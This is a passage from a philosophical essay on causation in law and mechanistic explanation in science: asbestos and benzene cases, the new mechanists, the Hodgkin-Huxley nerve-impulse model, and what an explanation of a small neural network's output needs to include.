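The Milwards eventually lost in the First Circuit's *Milward v. Rust-Oleum Corporation* (2016), where the issue was whether benzene had caused Milward's own leukaemia. Their medical expert argued mainly from biology that no level of exposure is safe, and said this conclusion did not depend on any study of exposed workers. The trial judge rejected the theory because nobody could test it with a known rate of error, and the Milwards did not seriously defend it on appeal.

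The expert also compared Milward's exposure with published studies. Another witness had estimated it at 25.6 ppm-years, a unit that combines the concentration in the air with the length of time at work. Some studies found a higher risk of APL above levels such as 8 ppm-years, while others found no increase in leukaemia below 40. Milward's exposure fell between these levels, so the comparison depended on which studies were right, but the expert declined to weigh them. An argument by elimination also failed, because 70 to 80% of APL cases have no known cause. The judge excluded the testimony, and the appeals court agreed.

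In the House of Lords case *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the only difficulty was proving specific causation. Three men had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after breathing in asbestos dust at work. Nobody disputed that asbestos had caused it, but the men had been exposed in more than one job, and scientists could not determine which exposure was responsible. Mr Matthews, for example, had worked for two companies, both of which admitted exposing him unlawfully. The Court of Appeal had applied the but-for test and rejected all three claims, because no claimant could prove that he would probably have stayed healthy without a given employer's dust.

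The NESS test would not have helped, since nobody knew which fibres belonged to the set that produced the cancer. The House of Lords nevertheless ruled unanimously for the claimants, in five separate judgments. According to the law firm CMS's *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development*, the reason was that any injustice to an employer who had broken its duty was "heavily outweighed by the injustice of denying redress to a victim". The ruling rested openly on policy, and it shows that judges who can't establish the causal facts may change what a claimant has to prove. It doesn't refute Hart and Honoré, who said only that causal questions are often factual.

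The judges each described the limits of their decision in slightly different terms, as Lord Hoffmann observed in the House of Lords' *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006). *Barker* made each employer liable only for its share of the risk, but Parliament changed the rule the same year. Anyone who wrongfully exposes a victim to enough asbestos to materially increase the risk is now liable for all of the damage.

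The UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) shows how far this rule departs from ordinary proof. Enid Costello had died of mesothelioma. Her employer had added only 18% to the asbestos that she would have breathed from the general atmosphere anyway. If the risk rises in proportion to exposure, the probability that the employer's share caused the disease is:

0.18 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 0.15

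The employer argued that the claimant had to show that the exposure had more than doubled the risk. If exposure multiplies a risk by r, the probability that it caused a given case is (r − 1) ÷ r, which exceeds one half only when r is greater than 2. The court rejected the argument for mesothelioma and held the employer liable, although the probability that its exposure had caused the disease was only about 0.15. That is lower than the probability of 0.6 on which Thomson's critics would have made Red Cab pay without a causal connection.

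### Whether proof of a cause requires a mechanism

Lord Phillips explained in *Sienkiewicz* that the cause of an injury is seldom disputed after an accident, because a medical expert can describe "the precise mechanism" that produced it. When medicine has not yet identified the mechanism, a court may infer a cause from what usually happens. In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1973), which he discussed, a brick kiln worker won his case after developing dermatitis. He had no shower at work and cycled home covered in dust and sweat. The doctors agreed that washing would have reduced the risk, though they could not say exactly how brick dust causes dermatitis. Lord Reid accepted that the evidence did not explain why the journey home added to the risk, but wrote that "experience shows that it is so."

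Lord Phillips also quoted Lord Prosser, who in 1998 had considered whether a road accident could have brought on a man's multiple sclerosis. Prosser wrote that people more readily conclude that A caused B if they can identify, or at least imagine, a mechanism connecting them. Without a mechanism, a single coincidence proves little, but if B follows A often enough, the pattern can justify concluding that A causes B. People reach countless causal conclusions this way before anyone discovers the mechanism.

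In a 2007 article on the health sciences, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson made the stronger claim that, to establish causation, scientists normally need evidence both that the cause and effect are correlated and that a mechanism links them. Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. A correlation may come from a common cause, as with the barometer and the storm, and a mechanism may make no overall difference because another mechanism cancels its effect. Yafeng Shan and Williamson later developed this into a view they call evidential pluralism and extended it to the social sciences and law.

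The two Milward decisions fit the thesis fairly well. Evidence about mechanism made up for weak statistics on whether benzene can cause APL, but a theory based on biology alone failed to show that it had caused Milward's. The First Circuit did not adopt the thesis as a rule, however. It held that inferring a cause does not require any particular type of evidence, and it cited the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill, who had listed nine considerations, including biological plausibility, and treated none as indispensable. A defender of the thesis could answer that the court was deciding only whether a jury might hear the evidence, which calls for a lower standard.

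The main objection is that people have established causes without knowing the mechanism. In Vienna in the 1840s, Ignaz Semmelweis showed that far fewer women died of childbed fever when doctors disinfected their hands, long before anyone had identified the bacteria responsible. A large randomised trial also appears to establish a cause without identifying the mechanism, since random assignment makes a common cause unlikely. But Russo and Williamson require only evidence that a mechanism exists, not a description of it. Their defenders can therefore reply that a good trial supplies this evidence by ruling out other explanations of a correlation. This reply saves the thesis but weakens it considerably, because if a correlation can be evidence for its own mechanism, a strong enough statistical study meets both requirements without anyone looking inside the system.

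Hart and Honoré, Wright and Thomson all defend causal standards, although Thomson's is a standard for evidence and not a definition of a cause. Saks and Kidd see no need for Thomson's standard. Russo, Williamson and Shan hold that a mechanism must also be shown, but they would accept one that nobody can yet describe. None of these authors defends a complete mechanistic standard, and none of these courts applied one. Courts have a reason to require less, because they must settle a dispute on the evidence that the parties have. That reason does not automatically apply to duties to explain automated decisions. Prosser remarked that a medical expert who found a hypothesis slightly more likely than not would treat this as the start of further inquiry, whereas a civil court must accept it as proof.

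## Parts, activities and interventions, 1993 to 2011

Salmon distinguished constitutive from etiological explanation but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, developed an account of only the latter. From the 1990s, a group of philosophers now usually called the new mechanists, who mostly studied biology and neuroscience, took up constitutive explanation. They asked what a description of a system's parts must include to explain the system's behaviour, and how scientists can tell which parts matter to that behaviour.

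### Dividing up a system

William Bechtel and Robert Richardson started from how scientists discover mechanisms. In *Discovering Complexity* (1993) they described two strategies that usually go together. Decomposition divides a system's overall activity into simpler activities that could jointly produce it. Localisation assigns each simpler activity to a part of the system. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of memory for events, which researchers divide into encoding, storage and retrieval. They may then divide encoding again, because people might encode the order of events differently from where they happened. To localise these activities, a researcher would look for the brain structures that perform them.

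The strategies work best on systems that Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, called "nearly decomposable", meaning that their elements fall into groups and interact more strongly within a group than between groups. Simon argued in 1969 that evolution tends to produce such systems, and illustrated the reason with two watchmakers who are constantly interrupted. One builds stable sub-assemblies and loses only the unfinished one at each interruption, while the other builds each watch as a single piece and has to start again every time.

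Localisation can go wrong when researchers assign a process to a part before decomposing the process. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner found that juice pressed from yeast could turn sugar into alcohol without any living cells, and he credited a single substance, which he named zymase. Biochemists later discovered that about a dozen enzymes carry out the conversion in sequence. Buchner had looked in the right place but assigned the whole process to one part. In other systems many parts share an activity, so researchers eventually have to give up looking for a single location.

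### Entities and activities

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) proposed the best-known definition of a mechanism. They defined mechanisms as entities and activities arranged so that they regularly bring about a change from certain starting conditions to certain finishing conditions. Entities are things such as cells and molecules, and activities are what they do, such as bind, bend and open. Machamer and colleagues insisted that mechanisms include both. For example, they held that, strictly speaking, something penicillin does cures pneumonia, rather than penicillin itself. They thought that Salmon's talk of marks and conserved quantities left out most of what biologists know about such activities.

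They held that a complete description must run from start to finish without gaps. If a scientist draws a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow must stand for an activity that the scientist can specify. But the description need not go down to fundamental physics. Molecular biologists normally stop at molecules and chemical bonds, which they treat as unproblematic, and other fields stop at other levels.

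Machamer and colleagues' main historical case is the discovery of how cells make proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids in a particular order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram of the process that included the energy source and the place in the cell where the chain forms, but no step that put the amino acids in order. They call this kind of description a mechanism sketch, meaning an incomplete one with gaps or placeholder terms where parts or activities are unknown.

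The following year the molecular biologist James Watson drew a diagram that filled this gap. He adapted an idea of the physicist George Gamow and proposed that an RNA molecule has a row of differently shaped holes. Each amino acid would drop into a hole that fitted it, and neighbouring amino acids would then bond. The proposal was easy to understand and consistent with the evidence of the time, but it was wrong. Most of a cell's RNA is in its ribosomes, where proteins form. By 1958 researchers had found that this RNA is very similar even in species whose DNA is very different, so its holes could hardly account for the differences between their proteins.

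The ordering turned out to depend on hydrogen bonding, a weak chemical attraction, and not on shape:

1. The cell copies a stretch of DNA into messenger RNA, which carries the order.
2. The messenger RNA attaches to a ribosome.
3. Molecules of transfer RNA bring the amino acids, and each bonds to a matching place on the messenger RNA.
4. The ribosome holds the amino acids in position while they join into a chain.

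Watson's holes show that an account can supply a missing step and still be false. Machamer and colleagues accept this, since they think a description makes a phenomenon intelligible if it shows how the parts could have produced it. Anyone who demands an account without gaps must therefore separately demand that it be correct. Critics also pointed out that the definition doesn't settle which activities are relevant, because marking a cue ball with chalk is as much an activity as pushing it.

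### Woodward's interventions

James Woodward, whose early work Hitchcock had used against Salmon, had an answer to the problem of relevance. In *Making Things Happen* (2003) he based causation on interventions, and defined them more strictly than as a change to one variable. Let X and Y be variables, and let I be something that an experimenter does to X. It is an intervention on X with respect to Y if:

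1. I causes X to take a certain value.
2. While I does so, X no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. I affects Y, if at all, only by way of X.
4. I has no correlation with any other cause of Y that bypasses X.

X is then a cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability.

The barometer shows why all four conditions are needed. Someone who pushes the needle down with a finger sets the reading and disconnects it from the air pressure that normally moves it. The push could affect the weather only through the reading. The person must not time the push by looking at the sky, because storms would then follow the pushes without being caused by them. If all four conditions hold, storms are no more frequent after a push than at other times, so the reading does not cause them.

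Woodward required an explanation to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, that is, to show how the outcome would have changed if the factors in the explanation had been different. This excludes irrelevant factors, such as John Jones's pills and the chalk on the cue ball, because changing them would have made no difference to the outcome. The requirement also handles the two fires, because an investigator may hold one variable fixed while changing another. If fire B is already out, putting out fire A saves the house.

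Some explanations answer more of these questions than others. Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* gives the example of Snell's law, which a physicist can use to calculate the angle at which light bends as it passes from water into glass. Changing the beam's angle of arrival changes the angle at which it continues, so the law can explain why a beam took one path and not another. It does not explain why light bends at all, which is a constitutive question that a physicist has to answer by looking at the underlying process.

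### A test for components

Only some parts of a nerve cell help to produce a nerve impulse, or action potential, which is a brief reversal of the voltage across the cell's membrane. The impulse begins when sodium ions, which are electrically charged atoms, rush into the cell through sodium channels, proteins with a pore that can open and close. The cell's DNA has no bearing on the shape of the impulse. Craver says a part has constitutive relevance to a whole's behaviour when the part's activity contributes to that behaviour, so the sodium channels are constitutively relevant to the impulse and the DNA is not.

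In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test for it, known as mutual manipulability. A part is a component of the mechanism if it passes three steps:

1. *The part is inside the system.* Sodium channels are in the cell's membrane.
2. *Some intervention on the part changes what the system does.* The poison tetrodotoxin blocks the channels, and the cell stops producing impulses.
3. *Some intervention on what the system does changes the part.* When researchers inject current to make the cell fire, the channels open.

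The test works in both directions because either one alone would admit irrelevant parts. Stopping a person's heart would end a recitation from memory, but getting the person to recite makes little difference to the heart. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, imagines the reverse case, in which a cell's membrane vibrates slightly whenever a chemical signal arrives, with no further consequences. Stimulating the cell would make the membrane vibrate, but damping the vibration would not change the cell's response.

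Craver meant the test only as a sufficient condition. A real component can fail it, for example if a backup takes over when a researcher disables the component.

Passing the test doesn't show that someone has divided the system sensibly, either. Franklin-Hall describes a neuron as four large chunks, each changing state and so changing the next, until the last releases a chemical signal. This description is true and follows the causal order, but nobody would accept it as a good explanation. Each chunk would also pass Craver's test, since blocking it stops the signal and stimulating the neuron changes the chunk. Craver lists further marks of a real part, including a stable cluster of properties and the possibility of detecting it by several independent methods. These are good reasons to reject an invented part, but they are less useful against a badly drawn boundary. Franklin-Hall concludes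 that the mechanists have promised a standard for choosing parts but not yet supplied it. This is a serious criticism for anyone who wants to explain a neural network whose meaningful parts nobody has yet identified.

### Changing the whole without changing the parts

In 2016 the philosophers Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected that the test is incoherent. Woodward's third condition allows an intervention to affect Y only through X. But the opening of the channels is part of the firing of the cell, so making the cell fire also changes the channels, and not as a later effect of the firing. Such an intervention is "fat-handed", meaning it changes more than one relevant variable at once. If step 3 requires an intervention in Woodward's sense, no part can pass it.

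Craver could not reply that the cell's firing causes its channels to open, because he denied that a whole and its parts can be causally related. A cause has to be distinct from its effect, and a whole isn't distinct from its parts. Baumgartner and his colleagues based their own criterion on the difficulty. They argued that if nobody can find a way to change the whole without directly changing some part, the best explanation is that the part helps make up the phenomenon.

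The blog post *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* replies to a later version of the objection by arguing that scientists perform such experiments all the time, so something must be wrong with the critique. This reply is too quick, because the critics can agree that neuroscientists stimulate cells and record from channels and still ask what the results establish.

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, revised the test in response. They now describe the phenomenon as a process with an input and an output, such as the current that a researcher injects and the impulse that follows. The experiment in step 3 is then an intervention on the input, and the experiment in step 2 is an intervention on the part, followed by a measurement of the output. Each tests an ordinary causal claim:

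injected current → channels open

channels open → impulse

*Mutual manipulability and causal inbetweenness* (2018) argued that interventions on a whole break the rules for ideal interventions. Craver and colleagues later proposed a pair of "matched interlevel experiments", neither of which requires intervening on the whole. Together, the results are evidence that the channels lie causally between the input and the output. On the new view, a part is constitutively relevant if it lies causally between the two.

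*Rethinking interlevel experiments* grants that the revision removes the incoherence, but objects that it does so by reducing constitution to a kind of causation, which leaves nothing distinctive about the relation between whole and part. The revision does seem to lose this distinction, but the loss matters little for explaining decisions, because someone who asks how a system got from a particular input to a particular output is asking about what happens between them.

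### The equation for the nerve impulse

The case that mechanists and their critics have argued over most is older than any of these theories. According to *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley began recording currents from the giant nerve fibres of squid in Plymouth in the summer of 1947. At rest, the inside of a nerve cell is typically 60 to 70 millivolts (mV) more negative than the outside. During an impulse the voltage rises rapidly to about +35 mV, falls below its resting level and then recovers. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, showed that they could calculate this sequence from an equation for the current:

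I = C × dV/dt + GK × n⁴ × (V − VK) + GNa × m³ × h × (V − VNa) + GL × (V − VL)

The symbols stand for the following:

- I is the total current through a given area of membrane.
- V is the difference between the present voltage and the resting voltage, and dV/dt is the rate at which it changes.
- C is the capacitance of the membrane, its ability to store charge.
- GK, GNa and GL are the maximum conductances for potassium, for sodium and for a small leakage of other ions. Conductance measures how easily ions pass.
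- VK, VNa and VL are the values of V at which there is no net flow of the ions concerned.
- n, m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that change with voltage and time.

The first term is the current that charges the membrane. Each of the others is a conductance multiplied by a voltage difference, following Ohm's law. At any moment, n⁴ is the fraction of the maximum potassium conductance that is available, and m³ × h is the corresponding fraction for sodium. When the voltage passes a threshold, sodium conductance increases first, and sodium flows in and raises the voltage. Potassium conductance increases more slowly, and potassium flows out and lowers the voltage again.

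Hodgkin and Huxley could measure the conductances, but they obtained n, m and h by fitting curves. They used a voltage clamp, a device that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage and measures the current needed to keep it there. After a sudden change in voltage, the potassium conductance rose with a delay, but when they restored the resting voltage it fell without one. To reproduce this they supposed that n obeys a simple equation:

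dn/dt = α × (1 − n) − β × n

Here α and β depend only on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley then made the conductance proportional to the fourth power of n. When n is halfway between 0 and 1, the conductance is only a sixteenth of its maximum, because 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. If n is falling from 1, the conductance has already lost fifteen sixteenths by that point. The same equation therefore makes the conductance rise slowly at first but fall immediately.

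In one experiment they set GK at 24.31 millisiemens per square centimetre. After voltage changes of 10 mV and 100 mV, the final conductances were:

24.31 × 0.496⁴ ≈ 1.47

24.31 × 0.953⁴ ≈ 20.05

Hodgkin and Huxley had measured conductances of 1.47 and 20.00. The agreement proves nothing, since they had calculated n from these measurements. They also chose the speed of each rise to best fit the rest of the curve. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the initial delay better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication. Sodium conductance rises and then falls even at a constant voltage, so for sodium they used two variables, m for the rise and h for the decline.

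The main success was that equations fitted to clamped membranes also predicted the shape, threshold and speed of ordinary impulses in unclamped membranes.

### Why Craver called it a sketch

In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model*, Craver calls the model an apparent "dream case" for the view that explaining means deducing from laws. The model combines laws of physics and chemistry with particular conditions, and the features of the nerve impulse can be deduced from them. But Hodgkin and Huxley warned readers not to take its success as evidence that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changed.

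They did suggest what the powers might mean. Perhaps potassium can cross the membrane only where four charged particles have all moved into position. If each particle is in position with probability n, independently of the others, the probability that all four are in position is n⁴. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains that this fits the curves because ions can pass only after every particle has arrived, but are stopped as soon as one leaves. For sodium, m³ × h would be the probability that three activating particles are in position and no blocking particle is. But Hodgkin and Huxley stressed that very different equations could have fitted the data equally well.

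Craver concluded that Hodgkin and Huxley had a mechanism sketch in 1952. They knew that changes in permeability let ions flow, and that this flow changes the voltage. They did not know what changed the permeability, so they described the changes numerically, using the variables n, m and h. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk remarked that tables of measured conductances could have served the same purpose. Even the word "channel" began as a placeholder. The biophysicist Bertil Hille recalled that at annual meetings between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word to say first that it had no mechanistic implications.

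Biologists filled the gap over the following decades. *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* dates the confirmation of ion channels to 1976, when Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann used a new technique, the patch clamp. It dates the first crystallised potassium channel to 1998. In the textbook account of the sodium channel, a spiral section of the protein carries positive charges. The rising voltage inside the cell pushes these charges outwards, the spiral turns and the pore opens. A ball of protein on a flexible chain later plugs the pore. These parts and activities explain changes that the 1952 equations only described. Craver holds that scientists could not explain the impulse until they had found this mechanism.

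It is now hard to look at the equation without thinking of these parts. *Acoustic neuromodulation* even credits the 1952 model with postulating ion channels, but *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that Hodgkin and Huxley never mentioned them in their papers.

### The case that it already explained

Levy, in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley’s Achievement?*, points out that immediately after their warning, Hodgkin and Huxley said they considered it established that fairly simple changes in permeability were "a sufficient explanation of the wide range of phenomena" they had fitted. Levy argues that Craver treats two questions as one. The model indeed doesn't explain why an individual gate in the membrane opens, but Levy thinks it does explain how the opening and closing of many gates adds up to an impulse.

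The answer requires very little information about the gates. Each is either open or closed, the voltage determines its probability of being open, and it opens independently of the others. If that probability is one half, the average number open among N gates is N ÷ 2, and the typical deviation is √N ÷ 2. With 10 gates, the average is 5, give or take 1.6, so the number open fluctuates a lot. With 10,000 gates, it is 5,000, give or take 50, a deviation of only 1%. A membrane can have thousands of channels per square micrometre, so random events at single gates add up to a smooth current that equations can describe.

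Levy says that Hodgkin and Huxley had some evidence for this picture. They had ruled out the rival idea that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a carrier molecule, because the carriers would have produced a large outward current that never appeared in the recordings. In 1980 Fred Sigworth and Neher recorded from single sodium channels and found currents that switched on and off at random. The sum of several hundred recordings resembled the current of a whole cell. None of this depended on knowing what the channels were made of. Levy therefore regards the model as an abstraction that leaves out detail on purpose, rather than a sketch with gaps that someone ought to fill.

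Levy is right that the shape of the impulse follows from the permeability changes, whatever causes them. But nobody in 1952 could explain those changes, as Craver rightly points out, though he allows that what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about ions and membranes was already a partial explanation. Levy admits that they never explicitly described independent gates, and the direct evidence for such gates came almost thirty years later, so the idea was still partly a conjecture in 1952. Whether a model explains therefore depends on which phenomenon someone wants to explain and on the evidence that the model's parts exist. How much detail a model needs became a separate dispute.

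### From possible to actual mechanisms

In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver generalised the lesson they drew from such cases into the "model-to-mechanism mapping" requirement. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. The requirement concerns constitutive explanations in neuroscience, and a model can meet it without including every detail.

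In 1952 the voltage and conductances in Hodgkin and Huxley's equation corresponded to real properties of the membrane, but n, m and h did not correspond to anything yet identified. Researchers later discovered that the potassium channel has four subunits that change shape as it opens. The fourth power therefore has a counterpart, although the subunits do not travel across the membrane as the imagined particles did. Craver regards the match as luck. The equation has not changed, and researchers can read parts of a mechanism into it only because the channels were discovered.

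The particles and Watson's holes belonged to what Craver calls how-possibly accounts, which are conjectures about parts that would produce the phenomenon if they existed and worked as described. A how-actually account describes the parts that really produce the phenomenon. How-plausibly accounts fall between the two and fit what scientists know about the parts so far. Correct outputs are not enough to move an account from one group to the next. People can multiply using two sticks marked with logarithmic scales, but most do not multiply that way. Similarly, one of the two small networks described earlier computes "exclusive or" by counting and cancelling. The other network obeys the same rule and could have used that method, but it works differently.

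Rival accounts usually agree about normal behaviour because scientists design them to reproduce it. Craver therefore recommends comparing them under abnormal conditions, for example when a drug blocks the phenomenon or an experimenter clamps the voltage. By-products can be just as informative. Hodgkin and Huxley noticed that sodium conductance grew by a factor of about 2.7 for every 4 mV. For a particle with a single electronic charge, that increase would take about 25 mV, so the moving part had to carry about 25 ÷ 4 ≈ 6 charges. Its movement should have produced a small current, which they did not find but later researchers did. This "gating charge" apparently plays no role in the electrical activity of nerve cells, but it matches the charge that the turning spiral carries across the membrane, and any how-actually account of the channel has to explain it.

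## How complete a mechanistic explanation must be, 2006 to 2020

In 2006, Craver defined an ideally complete description of a mechanism as one that includes all the parts, properties, activities and organisational features relevant to any aspect of the phenomenon. He placed it at the opposite end of a scale from the mechanism sketch, and thought that few models, if any, reach it. His expectation that an account of the sodium channel should cover even its gating charge reflects this ideal.

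Critics took mechanists to hold that more detail always makes an explanation better. Kaplan had encouraged this reading in 2011, when he called it highly plausible that a more accurate and detailed model explains better, other things being equal. Taken literally, this principle absurdly implies that adding any water molecule to an explanation of a nerve impulse would improve it, and that the best explanation of a neural network's answer would be a full trace of its computation, followed by a record of the electrons in the chip. In practice, scientists leave nearly everything they know out of their explanations.

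According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies that he held this view. He points out that he acknowledged in 2006 that an ideally complete explanation would often be unwieldy, and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details. Here he concedes a good deal, because if extra details are merely inconvenient, an account that included them would still be the better explanation, as with Railton's ideal text. Only human limits would stop people from using it. Craver needed a reason why most details don't belong even in an ideal explanation.

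### All and only the relevant factors

Craver and Kaplan proposed a standard of completeness in *Are More Details Better?* (2020). In their account, an explanation answers a question of the form "Why P rather than P′?", where P is what happened and P′ is a stated alternative. The complete mechanism for that contrast is the set of all and only the factors relevant to it, a standard they named "Salmon-completeness" after Wesley Salmon. Adding a detail improves an explanation only if the detail is one of those factors.

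An explanation of why one thing happened rather than another can leave out most details of the mechanism, because they would have been the same either way. For example, a nerve cell fired rather than staying at rest because the incoming current pushed its voltage past the threshold. The cell's DNA and the length of its fibre would have been the same if it had stayed at rest, so they don't belong in the explanation. An explanation of why the voltage peaked at about +35 mV rather than +50 mV can also leave out the strength of the current, because any current above the threshold produces much the same peak. The voltage stops rising at about +35 mV because the sodium channels close and potassium flows out.

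An investigator can find the relevant factors by comparing the actual mechanism with the most similar one that would have produced the alternative, and listing the differences. Sometimes many mechanisms could have produced the alternative. If the question is why the peak is +35 mV rather than anything higher, the answer should include only the differences from the actual mechanism that all mechanisms with a higher peak share.

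Such differences can be quite abstract. For example, one hypothesis is that a signal passes from one group of neurons to another, rather than dying out, because the groups are synchronised, so the receiving cells are excitable when the signal arrives. This hypothesis describes a mechanism without mentioning any particular cell or connection.

Craver and Kaplan accept that scientists may have good reasons to leave out relevant factors too. A simpler model is easier to work with and may apply to more systems. They regard these as virtues that don't make the model a better explanation.

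Whether a model explains anything at all can also depend on the question. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver (2023) discuss the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer and it pops, the law helps explain why, because it shows how the volume would have differed at a lower temperature. But it can't explain why gases expand when heated, because it only restates that they do. Siegel and Craver add that the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement serves only to separate explanations from such redescriptions.

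### Relevant and irrelevant weights

The two-input network that computes "exclusive or" by counting and cancelling is small enough to show exactly what a contrast leaves out. Suppose we multiply both weights into h1 by 10 and divide the weight from h1 to the output by 10:

h1 = ReLU(10 × x1 + 10 × x2)

y = 0.1 × h1 − 2 × h2

For the input (1,1), h1 is now 20 instead of 2. It still adds 2 to the output and h2 still subtracts 2, so the output is still 0. The full trace has changed for every input except (0,0), but the outputs are all the same. So someone who asks why the network outputs 0 rather than 1 for (1,1) doesn't need to know whether h1 was 2 or 20.

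These weights do affect the output. If we multiply the weights into h1 by 10 and change nothing else, the output for (1,1) rises to 20 − 2 = 18, so the weights are causes of the output by Woodward's test. But once we know how much h1 adds to the output, we learn nothing more about the answer from the weights that produced that amount. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. A complete explanation can therefore cite h1's contribution and omit the separate weights, provided someone has already recognised this contribution as the quantity to describe.

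A single weight can also be relevant to one contrast and irrelevant to another. If the weight from h2 to the output were −1 instead of −2, the network would answer 1 to (1,1), so this weight belongs in the explanation of why it answers 0. For the input (1,0), h2 is 0, so the network would answer 1 whatever the weight was, and an explanation of that answer should leave the weight out. An explainer therefore has to state which behaviour needs explaining before deciding whether a weight belongs in the explanation.

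### Models that leave out the mechanism

Other philosophers had been arguing for years that leaving things out can improve an explanation, and some of their proposals are easy to combine with Craver and Kaplan's standard. In 2013 Arnon Levy and William Bechtel described patterns of connection that recur in bacterial gene networks. In one, protein X switches on the gene for protein Y, and gene Z turns on only when X and Y are both present. Y takes time to build up, so a brief burst of X ends before Z can turn on, while a longer burst turns Z on. The network responds only to longer signals because of how its parts are connected, whichever genes occupy the three positions. Levy and Bechtel considered this a mechanistic explanation that abstracts from the chemistry. Craver and Kaplan can agree, since the chemistry is irrelevant to why the network responds only to longer signals rather than to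 all of them. The chemistry is relevant to why the cut-off is five minutes rather than ten.

In his 2008 book *Depth*, Michael Strevens gave a procedure for deciding what an explanation should omit. It starts with a causal account that entails the event, then removes or loosens each statement as far as possible while the account still entails the event. If a 10-kilogram cannonball breaks a window, the explanation omits the ball's exact mass, because any ball above some minimum mass would have broken the glass. It also omits the gravitational pull of Mars, although that did act on the ball. Strevens calls what remains the difference-makers. He requires the final account to describe one kind of causal process, because otherwise the loosening could produce "a heavy ball hit the window or a singer shattered it", which also entails that the glass broke. For Strevens, including the exact mass makes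 the explanation worse, so omitting it is more than a convenience.

Two papers from 2014 are harder to reconcile with the mechanists' views. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists both as the work of critics who see mechanism as an insistence on detail. In one, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discussed a simulation of fluids in which imaginary particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. No real fluid works like this, but the simulation reproduces the way a fluid in a pipe moves fastest in the middle and slowest near the walls. Batterman and Rice argued that the model explains the flow because physicists can show that the details that distinguish one fluid from another, and all fluids from the grid, make no difference to the flow at large scales. They denied that it explains the flow by having features in common with the fluid.

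A mechanist can answer that the imaginary particles conserve momentum when they collide, as real molecules do, so the model shares the features that matter. Batterman and Rice would reply that the interesting question is why only those features matter. This seems right, but their question is why many different systems behave alike. Explaining why one pipe carries less water than another still requires facts about the two pipes.

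In the other paper, Mazviita Chirimuuta argued that computational models in neuroscience can explain without describing a mechanism. Her main example is normalisation, in which a neuron's response depends on its own input divided by the activity of a whole group. In a simplified form:

response = own input ÷ (constant + total input to the group)

If the constant is 10, the neuron's own input 10 and the total 90, the response is 10 ÷ (10 + 90) = 0.10. If the light becomes ten times brighter, every input grows tenfold, and the response is 100 ÷ (10 + 900) ≈ 0.11. The response hardly changes, so it depends much more on the pattern of light than on overall brightness. Neuroscientists have found this computation in several senses and species, and different biological processes seem to carry it out. Chirimuuta argued that its efficiency explains its prevalence, because a neuron can fire only within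 a limited range and normalisation makes good use of that range.

Efficiency is a reasonable answer to why brains use normalisation rather than some other computation, but it leaves open how any particular neuron comes to divide one quantity by another. Siegel and Craver reply in this way to a similar argument about models of vision. In these models, the visual system uses Bayes' rule for updating probabilities to combine the light reaching the eye with expectations from past experience. Such a model can help explain why a person sees a green circle, since different light or expectations would have led them to see something else. According to Siegel and Craver, it doesn't explain why the person's visual system follows the rule. Their reply works because it separates these two questions, but it doesn't refute Chirimuuta's claim that some good questions about a system have no mechanistic answer.

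### Where to stop

Strevens's procedure and Craver and Kaplan's comparison both start with a description of the mechanism and remove what is irrelevant. Franklin-Hall raises a problem about where that description comes from. Her example of a neuron divided into four chunks showed that a true causal description can still divide a system badly. One could also describe a neuron atom by atom. The atoms are organised and interact causally, but no biologist would accept this description as an explanation of how the cell passes on a signal. She calls this a "zooming error".

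Mechanists usually respond that a mechanism's behaviour should be explained by its immediate components, and that each component's behaviour is a separate phenomenon with its own explanation. Franklin-Hall finds this response unstable. Mechanists reject a model that treats the whole cell as a black box on the ground that opening the box explains more, so they have to say why opening the smaller boxes inside doesn't explain more still. They also need a prior account of what a component is before they can identify the immediate ones.

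Franklin-Hall also argues that Craver's criteria for a real part don't settle its boundaries. An electron micrograph, for example, shows only how dense the material is in each region, and a scientist has to decide where one part ends and another begins. Requiring only some stability would admit the four chunks, while requiring the greatest stability would admit only the basic particles of physics and exclude even proteins, which lose their shape outside a narrow range of acidity. She objects that a philosopher who simply accepted whatever parts scientists in a field recognise would be reporting on science instead of explaining why its explanations are good.

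Conditional irrelevance partly answers her question about where to stop. Given which channels are open and when, the positions of the atoms inside them make no further difference to whether the cell fires. *Causal Explanation from a Conceptual Engineering Perspective* (Lee and Ross, 2026) gives a more practical answer, which is to stop at the causes that best serve control, prediction and generalisation. For example, exposure to a virus best explains measles in a population, as vaccination shows, and scientists know of no smaller-scale cause that gives better control over the disease.

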